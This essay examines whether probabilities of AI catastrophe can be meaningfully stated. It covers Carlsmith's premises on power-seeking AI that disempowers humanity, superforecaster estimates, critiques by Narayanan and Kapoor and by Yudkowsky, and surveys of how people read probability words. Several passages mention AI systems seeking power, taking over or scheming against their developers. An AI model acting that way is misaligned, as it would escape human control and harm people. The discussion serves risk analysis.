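*If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Alexander 2013) starts with a class at the Center for Applied Rationality, which rationalists set up to teach their methods. The instructor asked a student to suppose that his computer had a 5% chance of breaking in a given month. The student refused, because he would be "making the number up". Alexander answers that imperfect information is better than none. Even if the true chance is 20%, a guess of 5% still conveys that computers usually last the month.

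The Brier score supports his claim. A forecast's expected score is worse than the best possible score by the square of the forecast's error. If the true probability is 20%, this penalty is 0.0225 for someone who says 5%, 0.09 for someone who says 50%, and about 0.17 on average for someone who picks a number at random. But the penalty is too small for errors about rare disasters. Someone who says 10% when the right answer is 0.1% gets a penalty of only about 0.01, but might spend a hundred times too much on prevention.

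Alexander recognises that beating no information is a low bar, and that made-up figures should be compared with ordinary intuition. He uses a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer and about 950 of the 9,900 without it test positive, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Most doctors guess about 80%. Alexander argues that a doctor who has forgotten how common the disease is should make up a figure and do the calculation anyway. His advice works here even if the doctor guesses 10%, ten times too high, because the answer comes out at 48%, which is still much closer to the truth than 80%.

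The doctor's calculation works because two of its three inputs come from data and it corrects a known error in intuition. Someone who says "10%" about AI catastrophe without any calculation gets neither benefit. Someone who breaks the question into parts might correct an error in intuition, though every part is still a guess. Alexander also warns that arithmetic with made-up numbers can lead people to give everything they own to a crazy cult if it promises a large enough reward, even at a tiny probability, and that intuition is good at preventing this.

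*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) deals directly with one-off events such as AI destroying humanity. It begins with the difficulty of expressing probabilities in words. An expert might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, though the second would require new physics. The expert could invent stronger phrases, but percentages already offer a hundred options, and space agencies may want to act differently at 5% than at 25%.

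This argument is good against undefined phrases but weaker against a fixed vocabulary like the one in Directive 203, which puts 5% and 25% in different bands. Whole percentages also fail on Alexander's own example, since the probabilities for Pluto and Andromeda both round to zero. For very small risks, people need odds or orders of magnitude.

Alexander next answers the charge of false precision. He says that people who frequently use probabilities are well calibrated, and that the extra digits in superforecasters' estimates carry information. In his example, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. The team is well calibrated, other good forecasters would independently reach a similar number, and the number changes sensibly in response to news. An oil trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who used a random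 number. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of the event. He says anyone who objects can call it a "shmrobability", and his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

The case for the 17% is strong, but little of it applies to the 20%. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinctions, so nobody can check how well calibrated such forecasts are. Good forecasters who have studied AI risk also disagree, as the reviews of Carlsmith's work show. People can still update the number as news arrives and use it to make decisions, but they have less reason to expect it to improve those decisions. Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are more "lightly held" than those about impeachment, but thinks a probability is still the best way to state a lightly held opinion.

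That depends on his third step, which is that a probability need not reflect how much the speaker knows. He gives 50% for heads on a fair coin, on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and on an unknown process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had made a similar point. According to *The reluctance to give probabilities* (2008), Raiffa would give 50% both to heads on a fair coin and to either fighter winning a match between the world's best boxer and the world's best wrestler, if he had no idea who would win.

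Alexander is right that the coins are equivalent for a single bet, but they differ once someone can learn from earlier tosses. Suppose the biased coin lands on one side nine times out of ten, but we don't know which side. After one toss comes up heads, the chance of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 82%, while for the fair coin it stays at 50%. Someone deciding whether to pause AI development until researchers know more needs to know whether new evidence could change their 50% estimate in the same way. Alexander replies that a listener can always ask how much thought went into a number. That works in conversation, but people who read Hubinger's 10% in a headline can't ask, and they see no confidence rating beside it.

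Alexander adds that a person with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This doesn't really work, because the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. With the three outcomes "AI destroys the world", "AI harms it" and "AI improves it", the same reasoning gives one in three. But his main point still holds, because nobody has zero knowledge. Most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to start with a low figure, and AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, which is a reason to raise it. People disagree about how far to raise it.

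### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start effective altruism, gave the movement its most quoted estimate of AI risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI not aligned with human values would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

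Ord explained his reasoning in episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He thought there was about a 50% chance of people creating something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they did, humanity would lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives about 10%. Because he gave both estimates, readers can replace the one they disagree with. Someone who now thinks such AI is almost certain this century, but accepts the 20%, would get nearly 20%.

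He said that it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on these risks and call them only "serious" or "severe". People also take one-in-a-million risks seriously, for instance when they put on a seat belt to drive to the shops. He did not claim that his evidence would compel anyone else to accept his numbers. He called them order-of-magnitude estimates, so "1 in 10" covers roughly 3% to 30%. His estimates also assume that people will respond to the dangers. He put all existential risks combined at 1 in 6, but at about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly keeps ignoring them.

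Even Robert Wiblin, a sympathetic interviewer, introduced the figures as chances of human extinction, and Ord then gave his broader definition. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on an effective altruist forum, raises two further problems. Ord doesn't seem to define "unaligned AI" precisely, and when an estimate is high, the real risk could be many times lower but can't be a hundred times higher.

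### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021). He asks whether AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by controlling people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy. He gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

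In 2023 Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's forecasting project, published superforecasters' probabilities for the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) compares them with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The running totals below come from multiplying the probabilities in order.

| By 2070, given the premises above | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running total | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running total |
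|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
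| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his total to 5% and said he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. He gave numbers because he thought they communicated his views better than the phrase "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. But he asked readers to hold them "very lightly". With low and high guesses for each premise, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

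In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The report still lists the 2021 probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them changed. Raising the third from 40% to 80% would be enough to account for the increase, and so would several smaller increases. By leaving out the revised probabilities, Carlsmith lost much of what makes the method useful.

The method may also push estimates down. People hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability, so adding claims tends to lower the total. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to only 35%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People may also judge later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true, and a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking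 AI*, a commenter pointed out that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might run into catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under the second framing, several things have to go right for humanity to be safe.

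Carlsmith answered in the forum discussion that refusing to break up a claim can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. As a check, he redid the estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that the check was weak because he already had the first answer in mind. The superforecasters' answers are better evidence that breaking up a claim affects the estimate. Their probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but when asked about the whole argument they said 1%. Part of the gap may come from multiplying medians, which doesn't always give the same result as multiplying each forecaster's probabilities and then taking the median.

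Despite its faults, the breakdown shows where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree. They nearly agree on the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which he puts at 13.5% and they put at 10.4%. But Carlsmith thinks such a disaster would have a 40% chance of ending in the loss of human power, while the superforecasters say 5%. They also disagree about whether losing power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers largely an ethical question that forecasting skill can't settle. Seeing their answers made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he did not move far towards theirs, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and partly because superforecasters have less of a track record on long-term questions.

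Carlsmith thanks Christiano, Hubinger and Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on earlier drafts. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025, as he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). By then many people were stating a single p(doom) without any premises. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes Yudkowsky comparing the number to an astrological sign. It also quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who declines to give one because being asked for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

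## The case for giving no probability

Nanda objects to the habit of asking for quick numbers, but other critics think nobody has grounds for giving a probability of AI catastrophe, however carefully worded. Hubinger could answer a charge of vagueness by adding conditions and reasons to his 10%, but that would not satisfy a critic who thinks the 10% has no basis.

### Past cases, models and track records

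In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask readers to imagine the two of them announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would believe the number without evidence. In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: with the frequency of similar past events, with a reliable model of how the event would come about, or with a record of good judgement. They argue that none of these works for human extinction by AI.

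Narayanan and Kapoor limit the objection to public policy. They think companies and academics can forecast what they like, but a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. For example, they doubt that anyone could justify a ban on openly released AI models to the people it would make worse off. They largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They object that current probabilities of AI catastrophe are unreliable, and they accept that this could change.

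Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these provides much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

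*Not Even Wrong*, an essay from Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and philosophy, makes the same point with an argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Before giving a one-off event a probability, you have to decide what kind of event it is. Extinction by AI could count as a new technology going wrong or as a catastrophe for a species, and each description suggests a different number. The essay contrasts p(doom) with the work of the merchant John Graunt. In 1662, he used London's death records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, a figure anyone could check against the next year's records.

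But Hájek's problem applies to Graunt's figures too. A child's parents in 1662 would have had to choose between the figures for London, for their parish and for families as rich as theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree. The choice of class hardly matters for drivers but can change the answer for AI by orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to give a very wide range. Forecasters have also done well with less evidence than insurers have. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, before the invasion on 24 February. Still, Russia had attacked its neighbours before, so those forecasters had more evidence than anyone has for AI.

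A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but those estimates rest on much shakier assumptions and don't address loss of control. Carlsmith's six premises are a model of a kind, but he had to supply every input by judgement.

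Cosmos Institute adds that researchers can test the smaller claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes a model deceptive. But they have no tested way to get from such results to a probability of extinction, like the epidemiological models that connected hospital admissions to deaths from COVID-19. This is true, so nobody can say exactly how far a result should move an estimate, but people can often say in which direction. If safety techniques kept working on much more capable models, anyone who kept their estimate at 10% would need to explain why.

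The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from almost zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. They argue that a forecaster's record doesn't help, because success at predicting elections wouldn't make us believe someone who predicted an alien landing.

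Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could ever tell from a forecaster's record that she exaggerates rare dangers. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always states the true probability. The other does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

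That is too strong, because the calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores is luck. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Checking calibration can expose large exaggerations with even fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening, so when none does, we have good reason to doubt the forecaster. This test requires hundreds of rare events with deadlines, and skill at predicting them may not carry over to predicting extinction.

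Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. These are fair worries, but their argument about scoring is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and turns out wrong, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the higher end of her range. But as they explain in a footnote, she gets the best expected score by giving the average of the range. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The average is 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four figures, but it is the right one for a bet, for the same reason that 60% was right for the two urns of marbles. It depends almost entirely on how likely she thinks the 10% figure is.

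The best reply to the essay is a reader's comment beneath it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. The reader asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Saying that restrictions are "likely to increase" the risk is a claim about the probability of catastrophe, and it has no better basis than numerical estimates do.

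Their political principle could still hold, since a state may need stronger reasons to forbid something than to allow it. But the principle doesn't favor words over numbers. They praise a short statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety for its bluntness, though they disagree with it. If a government banned open models because experts had signed that statement, the people harmed by the ban would have the same complaint as if the experts had put the risk at 10%.

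### Ignorance and chance

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where you can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where you know too little to calculate them. Cosmos Institute objects that a p(doom) makes uncertainty look like risk. People can say "10%" about a well-studied machine or an unknown technology, even though they know far less about the technology.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes using Dempster–Shafer theory, an existing branch of mathematics, to report the difference. Lohn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). As an example, you might be about to roll a six-sided die and want to know how likely it is to show a star, but have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

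You know that one side in six has a star, so your evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for a claim. Two sides are certainly blank, so at most four can have stars. The figure of 4/6 is the Plausibility of a star, meaning whatever remains after you subtract the Belief that the claim is false:

Plausibility(star) = 1 − Belief(no star) = 1 − 2/6 = 4/6.

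The gap between the two, 3/6, is ignorance about the three unseen sides. Probabilities of a star and of no star have to add up to 1, but here the Beliefs add up to only 1/2. If someone insists on a probability, you could answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

The scheme can distinguish between people who give the same probability. A group of worried forecasters in one study put the probability of AI catastrophe at 25%, and Lohn describes two very different states of mind that would be consistent with that estimate.

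| | Belief | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert with no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

The scheme can also show that people with different probabilities partly agree. In the same study, the sceptics said 0.1% and the worried group said 25%. Both groups could still have had a Belief of 0.05% in catastrophe, if the sceptics thought there was strong evidence against it and the worried group thought there was almost none. It would then be more useful for them to debate the evidence against catastrophe than the evidence for it.

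This is a useful way to ask questions, but the arithmetic is less convincing. The probabilities in the table come from dividing the evidence for the claim by all the evidence, for and against, which leaves out ignorance. In effect, you assume that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen. One of Lohn's own examples is an expert with 20% support for catastrophe, nothing against it and 80% ignorance, for whom the formula gives an implausible probability of 100%.

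Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, it is about 4% by one standard rule and 3% by another. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are, like probability, "attempts to quantify the unknowable". Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe, but someone who thinks the evidence is too poor to support a probability is unlikely to accept two more numbers based on it.

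Ranges are a simpler way to express ignorance. The die has one, two, three or four stars, so the chance of rolling a star is between 17% and 67%, and a person who doesn't want to guess further can give that range as her answer. Philosophers call such credences imprecise. She would buy a ticket that pays $100 if a star comes up for $17 or less, and sell it for $67 or more. For the die, the ends of the range are the same as Belief and Plausibility, but Lohn warns that they can differ when experts contradict each other.

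A range can leave a decision open. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. It is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above 2%. A minister who thinks the probability is between 1% and 40% can't tell from that range whether to buy it. She could plan for the worst and buy it, or demand more proof and go without. Either way, she acts as if the probability were above or below 2%, even if she doesn't say so.

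A critic can fairly answer that judging whether the probability is above or below 2% is much easier than believing in 10%. That is why rough numbers are often enough. Cosmos Institute says that defenders of p(doom) must either treat the number as a rough heuristic and stop multiplying it by the value of the future, or treat it as a serious input to policy and hold it to serious standards. But a rough number can be a serious input. If the minister's range ran from 5% to 40%, the safeguard would be worth buying at every point in it, so she wouldn't need an exact figure. The warning applies much better to people who multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future lives, because an error in the probability can then greatly change the result.

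The essay also points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the chance of the next one. They fund several approaches, prefer cheap, reversible steps, and decide in advance which observed harms would make them do more. This is good advice for anyone who doesn't trust the estimates, but it doesn't settle how to divide money between pandemics and AI. Cosmos Institute concedes that research findings about deceptive models don't settle it either. Officials still have to compare the two dangers, and others can criticise the comparison more easily if it uses numbers.

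A speaker who gives only a range also conflates how likely the event is with how easily evidence would change their mind. Philosophers call a credence resilient when new evidence would hardly move it. As with Alexander's fair and biased coins, two dice can have the same probability of landing on a star but differ in resilience. If you have seen every side of a die and found two stars and four blanks, no further evidence can change your probability of 1/3. For the half-seen die, seeing one more side would change it to 1/2 or 1/4.

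So a person can give a single number and still admit how little they know, for example by saying "about 10%, but two years of good results from safety research would bring me down to 3%". A government can use that when deciding whether to wait for more research, as Obama could have used Friedman's advice about the Abbottabad raid.

### Arguing about the reasons instead

Yudkowsky's 2025 objection comes partly from exasperation. He writes that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for advanced AI at parties, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they began trading p(doom) instead. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces the thread, in which he compares the number to an astrological sign and also makes four objections.

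Two of them disappear if the speaker gives conditions and reasons along with the number. He wants probabilities that depend on what people do, and he notes that two people with the same number can have "wildly different models". One might say 10% because she doubts that anyone will build superintelligence this century, and another because he expects it soon but thinks it will be easy to control, so they would want different laws.

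His remaining objections apply even to a carefully worded number. He thinks most people lack the calibration training to give such a number meaningfully. He also thinks his own intuitions about the matter are only rough log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which every doubling of the odds is a step of the same size). Forcing such intuitions into an explicit figure, he says, may "do violence" to a person's thinking. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky has never defended this last claim at length, and that numbers have an obvious advantage because you can check them against each other. Neither side offers any evidence, and the answer may differ from person to person.

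Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than for a probability. Asking about policy can help settle a dispute. One commenter remembered a fruitless argument about the value of free speech that ended in agreement as soon as he described the rules he wanted for social media. But other commenters couldn't tell whether the question was about a treaty, a national regulator or the heads of the AI companies. Several different policies might each be enough, in which case none of them is necessary. Another commenter compared the question to asking, in 1875 or 1920, for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years. No policy could have guaranteed that. And if a policy only has to make extinction unlikely, people still need to give a number, because "unlikely" could mean 10% or 0.1%.

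One reply calls the chance of AI takeover "a totally reasonable question" and says it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing the danger. Another argues that anyone who works on preventing takeover should have rough estimates of its probability in different situations, such as AI systems that scheme against their developers, or a responsible company with a three-year lead. Researchers need these estimates to decide which situation to prepare for. Yudkowsky asked for probabilities that depend on people's actions, so he and his critics disagree less than the tone of the thread suggests. They still disagree about whether an overall probability is worth stating.

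A commenter blamed the fashion for p(doom) on an earlier post in which Yudkowsky measured humanity's prospects in log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about improving the log-odds and never gave an absolute number. Improvements may be all that matters to someone who has already decided to work on AI safety, but other people, such as a donor choosing between AI safety and mosquito nets, also need the absolute number. This is because the same improvement in odds can change the chance of survival by different amounts. Doubling odds of 1:99 raises the chance from 1% to about 2%, while doubling even odds raises it from 50% to 67%.

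The original post takes a middle position. It recommends that most people say "somewhere between X and Y", because a range still gives everyone common units, unlike words such as "probably not". It also recommends separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. One reply warns that readers will then quote the first figure as if it were the second, and press treatment of Hubinger's sentence suggests that they will.

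### What the number is for

The economist Tim Harford (2026) asks in *The problem with P(doom)* what people are trying to achieve with these forecasts. He has written a good deal about Tetlock's work and approves of Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but he observes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everyone's death.

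Harford writes that many predictions are small talk, like saying that Arsenal will win the Champions League. Others are bids for attention or reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the predictions that came true. King Louis XI of France is supposed to have planned to execute his astrologer, who saved his own life by predicting, when asked, that he would die three days before the king. Harford doubts that a "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI.

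These objections are to how people use the numbers, and a speaker who gives reasons and a deadline is doing more than making small talk. Harford's better argument is about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops. Even a perfect forecast of total demand wouldn't have saved them. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of catastrophe was exactly 10% wouldn't know whether to guard against cyberattacks, engineered viruses or a takeover. But the planners had asked the wrong question, and a numerical forecast of the share of computing done on laptops would have been very useful.

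The column quotes a BBC interview from September 2026 in which Hinton said that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A Chinese news report of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), adds that he thought it would be silly to say 1%. He can reject 1% without knowing how to estimate the risk, just as a person who can't tell how tall a tree is can still be sure that it is taller than a child. Hinton seems to have a coarse estimate, well above 1% and possibly near 10%, and no method he would defend for refining it.

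Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's figure of 10–20% for the coming decades as "not grounded on science". Hinton then told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). According to 凤凰网's account of the same interview, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he explained that people give a number to show that the risk is serious, although they don't know how serious.

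On this account, Hinton uses the number for emphasis, as he could use an adjective, but the bus example gives a fairly good reason to prefer the number. A passenger who hears of "a serious possibility" of a crash may well get on, as Kent's experience with that phrase suggests, while one who hears 10% will not. Whether the true figure is 5% or 20% makes no difference to the passenger, but it would matter to someone who averaged Hinton's number with other people's or multiplied it by eight billion lives. A person who offers a figure only for emphasis should warn listeners against using it in those ways.

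Huang called predictions of extinction within a few years irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). But he also told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to Dina (*Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). His deadline is much nearer than Hinton's, so both men could be right. Still, zero is a probability, and it needs evidence as much as 10% does. It is also the least cautious estimate he could give, because the rules of probability don't allow later evidence to raise an estimate of exactly zero.

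## Do listeners hear probability words alike?

People who refuse to give a probability of AI catastrophe usually call the danger "serious", "real" or "possible" instead. These words could convey much of what a number does if everyone understood them in the same way. Kent found that members of his own Board understood one such phrase differently, but he asked only a few colleagues. Researchers have since asked thousands of people about dozens of phrases.

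### Officers, analysts and an online quiz

*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter by the CIA's Richards Heuer, describes an experiment with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They read sentences that differed only in their probability phrase, such as "highly unlikely", and gave the percentage they would take each phrase to mean. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about the other phrases. They knew Kent's table but did not use it.

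Heuer also describes an analyst who wrote that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week", meaning a 30% chance. A colleague who helped him prepare the article had 80% in mind, and both believed they agreed until someone asked. Probability words can also make people think they disagree more than they do. Heuer argued for months with another colleague about a source. Heuer said the source was probably genuine, and the colleague said he was probably under hostile control. When they finally gave numbers, each gave his own view "at least 51%", and the argument ended.

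Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a larger survey, in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers matched 41 expressions to percentages from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers were within ten points of the most common one. "Almost certainly" passed easily, with 99% of analysts within ten points of 90%. "Serious possibility", the phrase in Kent's Yugoslav estimate, failed. The analysts' most common answer was 60%, but only 49% of them came within ten points of it, and the answers had two peaks. Wark gives the significant range as 25–95%, which is even wider than the disagreement Kent found on his Board.

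Only one of the 303 respondents thought none of the expressions could have a numerical equivalent. Wark admits that people who disliked the idea probably didn't return the questionnaire.

The largest open dataset comes from an online quiz. Participants compared pairs of phrases, then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases shown in random order (Kucharski, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of the answers from 5,174 people. The last column below leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of answers.

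| Phrase | Official British range | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | – | 2% | 1–10% |
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | 20% | 5–30% |
| Could happen | – | 40% | 15–60% |
| About even | – | 50% | 50–50% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | 60% | 25–80% |
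| Likely | about 55–75% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | 95% | 90–99% |

At least four in five participants gave exactly 50% for "about even". British intelligence has an official definition for "realistic possibility", but that phrase had the widest spread of answers of all 19, and its median was well above the official range. The medians for "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" were below their official ranges. An analyst who follows the British rules to report a small risk will therefore often lead people to think it is smaller than the analyst meant.

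The participants were volunteers, mostly well-educated people from Britain and the United States, so the general public may disagree more. A few participants seem to have misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, removes extreme answers for this reason, but a few mistakes like this make little difference to the medians or the middle 80%.

People agree much more about the order of the phrases than about the percentages they stand for. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis that Anthropic's model Claude produced on its own, ranked the phrases using only the paired comparisons and got almost the same order as from the percentages. Speakers can therefore use words to say that one danger is likelier than another, as long as the phrases are far enough apart ("likely" and "probable" were nearly interchangeable). But listeners can't tell from the words how much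 likelier it is, which a government needs to know when dividing money between two dangers.

### Does an official definition help?

The quiz tested how people interpret probability words without being given definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate research, defines such words for its readers. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. The ranges overlap, so something with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

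David Budescu and colleagues tested this vocabulary on more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. Participants read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues report in *Verbal probabilities* that 27% of participants' best estimates fell within the official range when they had a link to the table of definitions, which they opened only about one time in eight. The share rose to only 40% when the range appeared in brackets beside the word.

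One possible remedy is to define the terms according to how readers already interpret them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues took American participants' interpretations of four terms and set the boundaries between neighbouring terms where the interpretations crossed. By one of their two methods, "very likely" became 75–100% and "likely" 40–75%. They then checked British and Australian participants' answers against the new ranges. Between 40% and 43% of the answers fit, compared with about a quarter for the official ranges, even though these participants had been able to see the official table.

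Some of this improvement came from widening the ranges. The official range for "very likely" covers 10 percentage points and the new one covers 25, so more answers fit but the phrase is less precise. A list based on evidence also helps only where the old list was poor. Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts, using 34 Canadians to set the ranges and 27 Britons to test them. The new ranges fit 79% of the answers, against 56% for the list British Defence Intelligence was using. But on a shorter list of five common phrases, the American agencies' existing ranges fit 81%, slightly more than the new ones.

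Wintle and colleagues tested the American ranges on 924 volunteers, over half of them Australian. Each volunteer read eight sentences from intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability the writer might have meant. The researchers then measured how much the range from lowest to highest overlapped with the official one, as a share of the span the two covered together. For example, someone who thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% shares ten points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 10 ÷ 19, or 53%.

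| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% |
| The word, with a link to the table | 39% |
| The word, with the range appearing under the mouse | 40% |
| The word, with the range in brackets | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked it. A fixed vocabulary therefore helps a good deal if the writer prints the range each time a term is used, but very little if the range is in an appendix.

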